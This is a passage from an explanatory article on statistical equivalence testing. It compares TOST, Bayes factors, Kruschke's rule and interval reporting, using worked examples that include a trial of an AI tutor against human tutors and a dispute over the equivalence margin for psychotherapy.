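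Linde and colleagues saw an advantage in Bayes factors giving more balanced decisions when the true difference equalled the margin. A rule that declares equivalence in half of such trials may be reasonable if wrongly declaring equivalence is as bad as failing to detect it. The rule is harder to defend when a school would replace its human tutors based on the result.

Mayo (2025), in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, gives a more general reason to care about error rates. She holds that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that probably would have exposed the claim if it were false. By this standard, a Bayes factor just above 3 in the district's small trial is poor evidence of equivalence, because the district would get at least that much support for equivalence more than half the time even if the true gap were 5 points.

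Campbell and Gustafson also mention "magnitude-based inference," which became popular in sports medicine and led to many unreliable conclusions before statisticians worked out its error rates.

In *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*, Göppert, Meyen and Franz found another problem with the original comparison. Linde and colleagues had counted "undecided" and "not equivalent" as the same result because TOST does not separate them. When Göppert and colleagues separated them, Bayes factors were undecided more often when the interventions differed than when they were equivalent. This biased the method towards equivalence, and changing the thresholds by the same amount in both directions did not remove the bias. In *Comparing Frequentist and Bayesian Hypothesis Tests Using Regions of Decision*, the same researchers suggest using Kruschke's rule or its confidence-interval counterpart instead.

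### The LearnLM and Eedi trial

The LearnLM Team used Bayesian methods without a region of practical equivalence in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, published in December 2025. The team randomly assigned 165 pupils to receive either written hints after a mistake or tutoring by chat. It then randomly assigned each tutoring session to a human tutor or the supervised AI. The screen looked the same either way.

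The table gives the estimated success rates with their 95% credible intervals. The last column is a rough calculation from those intervals, using a region of 5 percentage points that the team did not set.

| Outcome | Human tutor | Supervised AI | Difference in points | Probability that the AI is better | Probability of a difference under 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) | +1.8 (−1.7 to +5.4) | 85% | 96% |
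| Overcame the misconception | 94.9% (92.6 to 96.8) | 95.4% (93.1 to 97.1) | +0.4 (−2.5 to +3.3) | 61% | over 99% |
| Answered the first question of the next unit | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) | +5.5 (−1.4 to +12.4) | 94% | 44% |

The probability that the AI is better does not measure equivalence. For misconceptions it is 61%, not far above 50%, yet this outcome has the best evidence that the two kinds of tutoring are close. A tiny trial could also produce a figure near 50% because it contained little information. The team notes that its method can give the probability that one intervention beats another "by a specific magnitude", but it published only the probability of any advantage.

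The team's overall claim, that pupils with the AI did "at least as well", holds up fairly well, because none of the three intervals includes a loss of more than 2.5 points. On misconceptions, human tutors beat written hints by an estimated 8.1 points (5.6 to 10.3), so even a loss of 2.5 points would satisfy the regulators' half rule. For the next unit, the human tutors' estimated advantage over hints was 4.6 points (−0.7 to +9.7). A 5-point region is too wide for that outcome, because it is larger than the estimated benefit of a human tutor.

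The design may also have reduced any difference between the two kinds of tutoring. The same tutors taught alone and supervised the AI, and some said they had learned new ways of teaching from it. The team acknowledges that the tutors may have used these in their own sessions.

### Why overlapping intervals do not show equality

For the next unit, the interval for human tutors ends at 65.4% and the one for the AI begins at 61.1%, so the two overlap. This means only that some success rates are compatible with both groups' results. The true rates could still be far apart, so the overlap doesn't show that the AI and the human tutors are equally good.

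The intervals for two averages can overlap even when the difference between the averages is statistically significant. Suppose students in the district average 60 points with the human tutor and 57 with the AI tutor, with 400 students per group. The standard error of each average is 1 point, so the 95% intervals are 58.0 to 62.0 and 55.0 to 59.0, which overlap. The standard error of the difference is √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, which is less than the sum of the two standard errors because chance errors in the two averages partly cancel out. The interval for the difference runs from −5.8 to −0.2. It excludes zero (p = 0.03), so the human tutor is better, but it includes losses larger than the 5-point margin, so the trial does not show equivalence.

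When two groups' estimates are equally precise, their 95% intervals can overlap even when the p-value for the difference is as low as 0.006. Researchers should therefore report an interval for the difference itself, as the LearnLM Team did.

### Intervals without a verdict

Amrhein, Greenland and their co-authors want researchers to report that interval and discuss the whole range of differences in it, rather than sort the result into a pass or a fail. Their objection to thresholds applies to Bayesian methods too, since a cutoff of 3 would separate Bayes factors of 2.9 and 3.1, which are almost the same evidence. An interval also shows how large the difference may be, which a p-value or a Bayes factor alone does not.

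Hlynsson and colleagues partly followed this approach. They ask readers to interpret their results "in estimation rather than decision terms", and list this among their departures from the registered plan. That is sensible for a trial that stopped early and had little chance of passing, but it also shows how researchers can move away from a verdict when a trial is too small to support the one they hoped for. They describe the difference as small and most of its credible values as "clinically negligible", although the interval includes a loss almost twice the margin.

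Interpreting an interval reported without a verdict also requires a margin, because a reader who calls a difference "small" is comparing it with something. So researchers who report only an interval still have reason to publish a margin in advance.

### Disagreements about method and about the margin

The next table shows the results of three methods on the district's trials that found a 1-point gap. The probabilities use a flat prior, and the Bayes factors use a prior with an SD of 10 points.

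| Students per group | Margin in points | TOST at 5% | Kruschke's rule | Probability of a gap within the margin | Bayes factor for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | Not shown | Undecided | 77% | 7 |
| 400 | 3 | Not shown | Undecided | 92% | 39 |
| 400 | 5 | Equivalent | Equivalent | 99.8% | about 780 |

With 400 students per group and a margin of 5 points, the methods agree. They disagree when the trial is small for its margin, mainly because a Bayes factor of 7 or 39 passes a conventional threshold that was not designed to limit false findings of equivalence to 5%.

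Matching the error rates for a particular trial would not settle every disagreement about method. Campbell and Gustafson explain that a conventional statistician keeps the same error rate whatever the sample size, while a Bayesian effectively changes it as the sample grows. Bayes factors minimise the average loss across the differences described by the prior, whereas conventional tests limit the risk of a false finding in the worst case. A regulator that judges many products may want to limit that risk, while a clinic making a single decision may prefer a probability that it can weigh against costs.

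The dispute over psychodynamic therapy, by contrast, was mostly about the margin. Leichsenring and colleagues defended a margin of 0.25 SD, while Rief and Hofmann's standard implied a margin of at most 0.05 SD for a typical comparator. With a flat prior, Steinert and colleagues' results at the end of treatment give about a 98% probability that the true difference is within 0.25 SD, and about a 1% probability that it is within 0.05 SD. Both sides could accept the same Bayesian analysis and still disagree about whether the therapies are equivalent.
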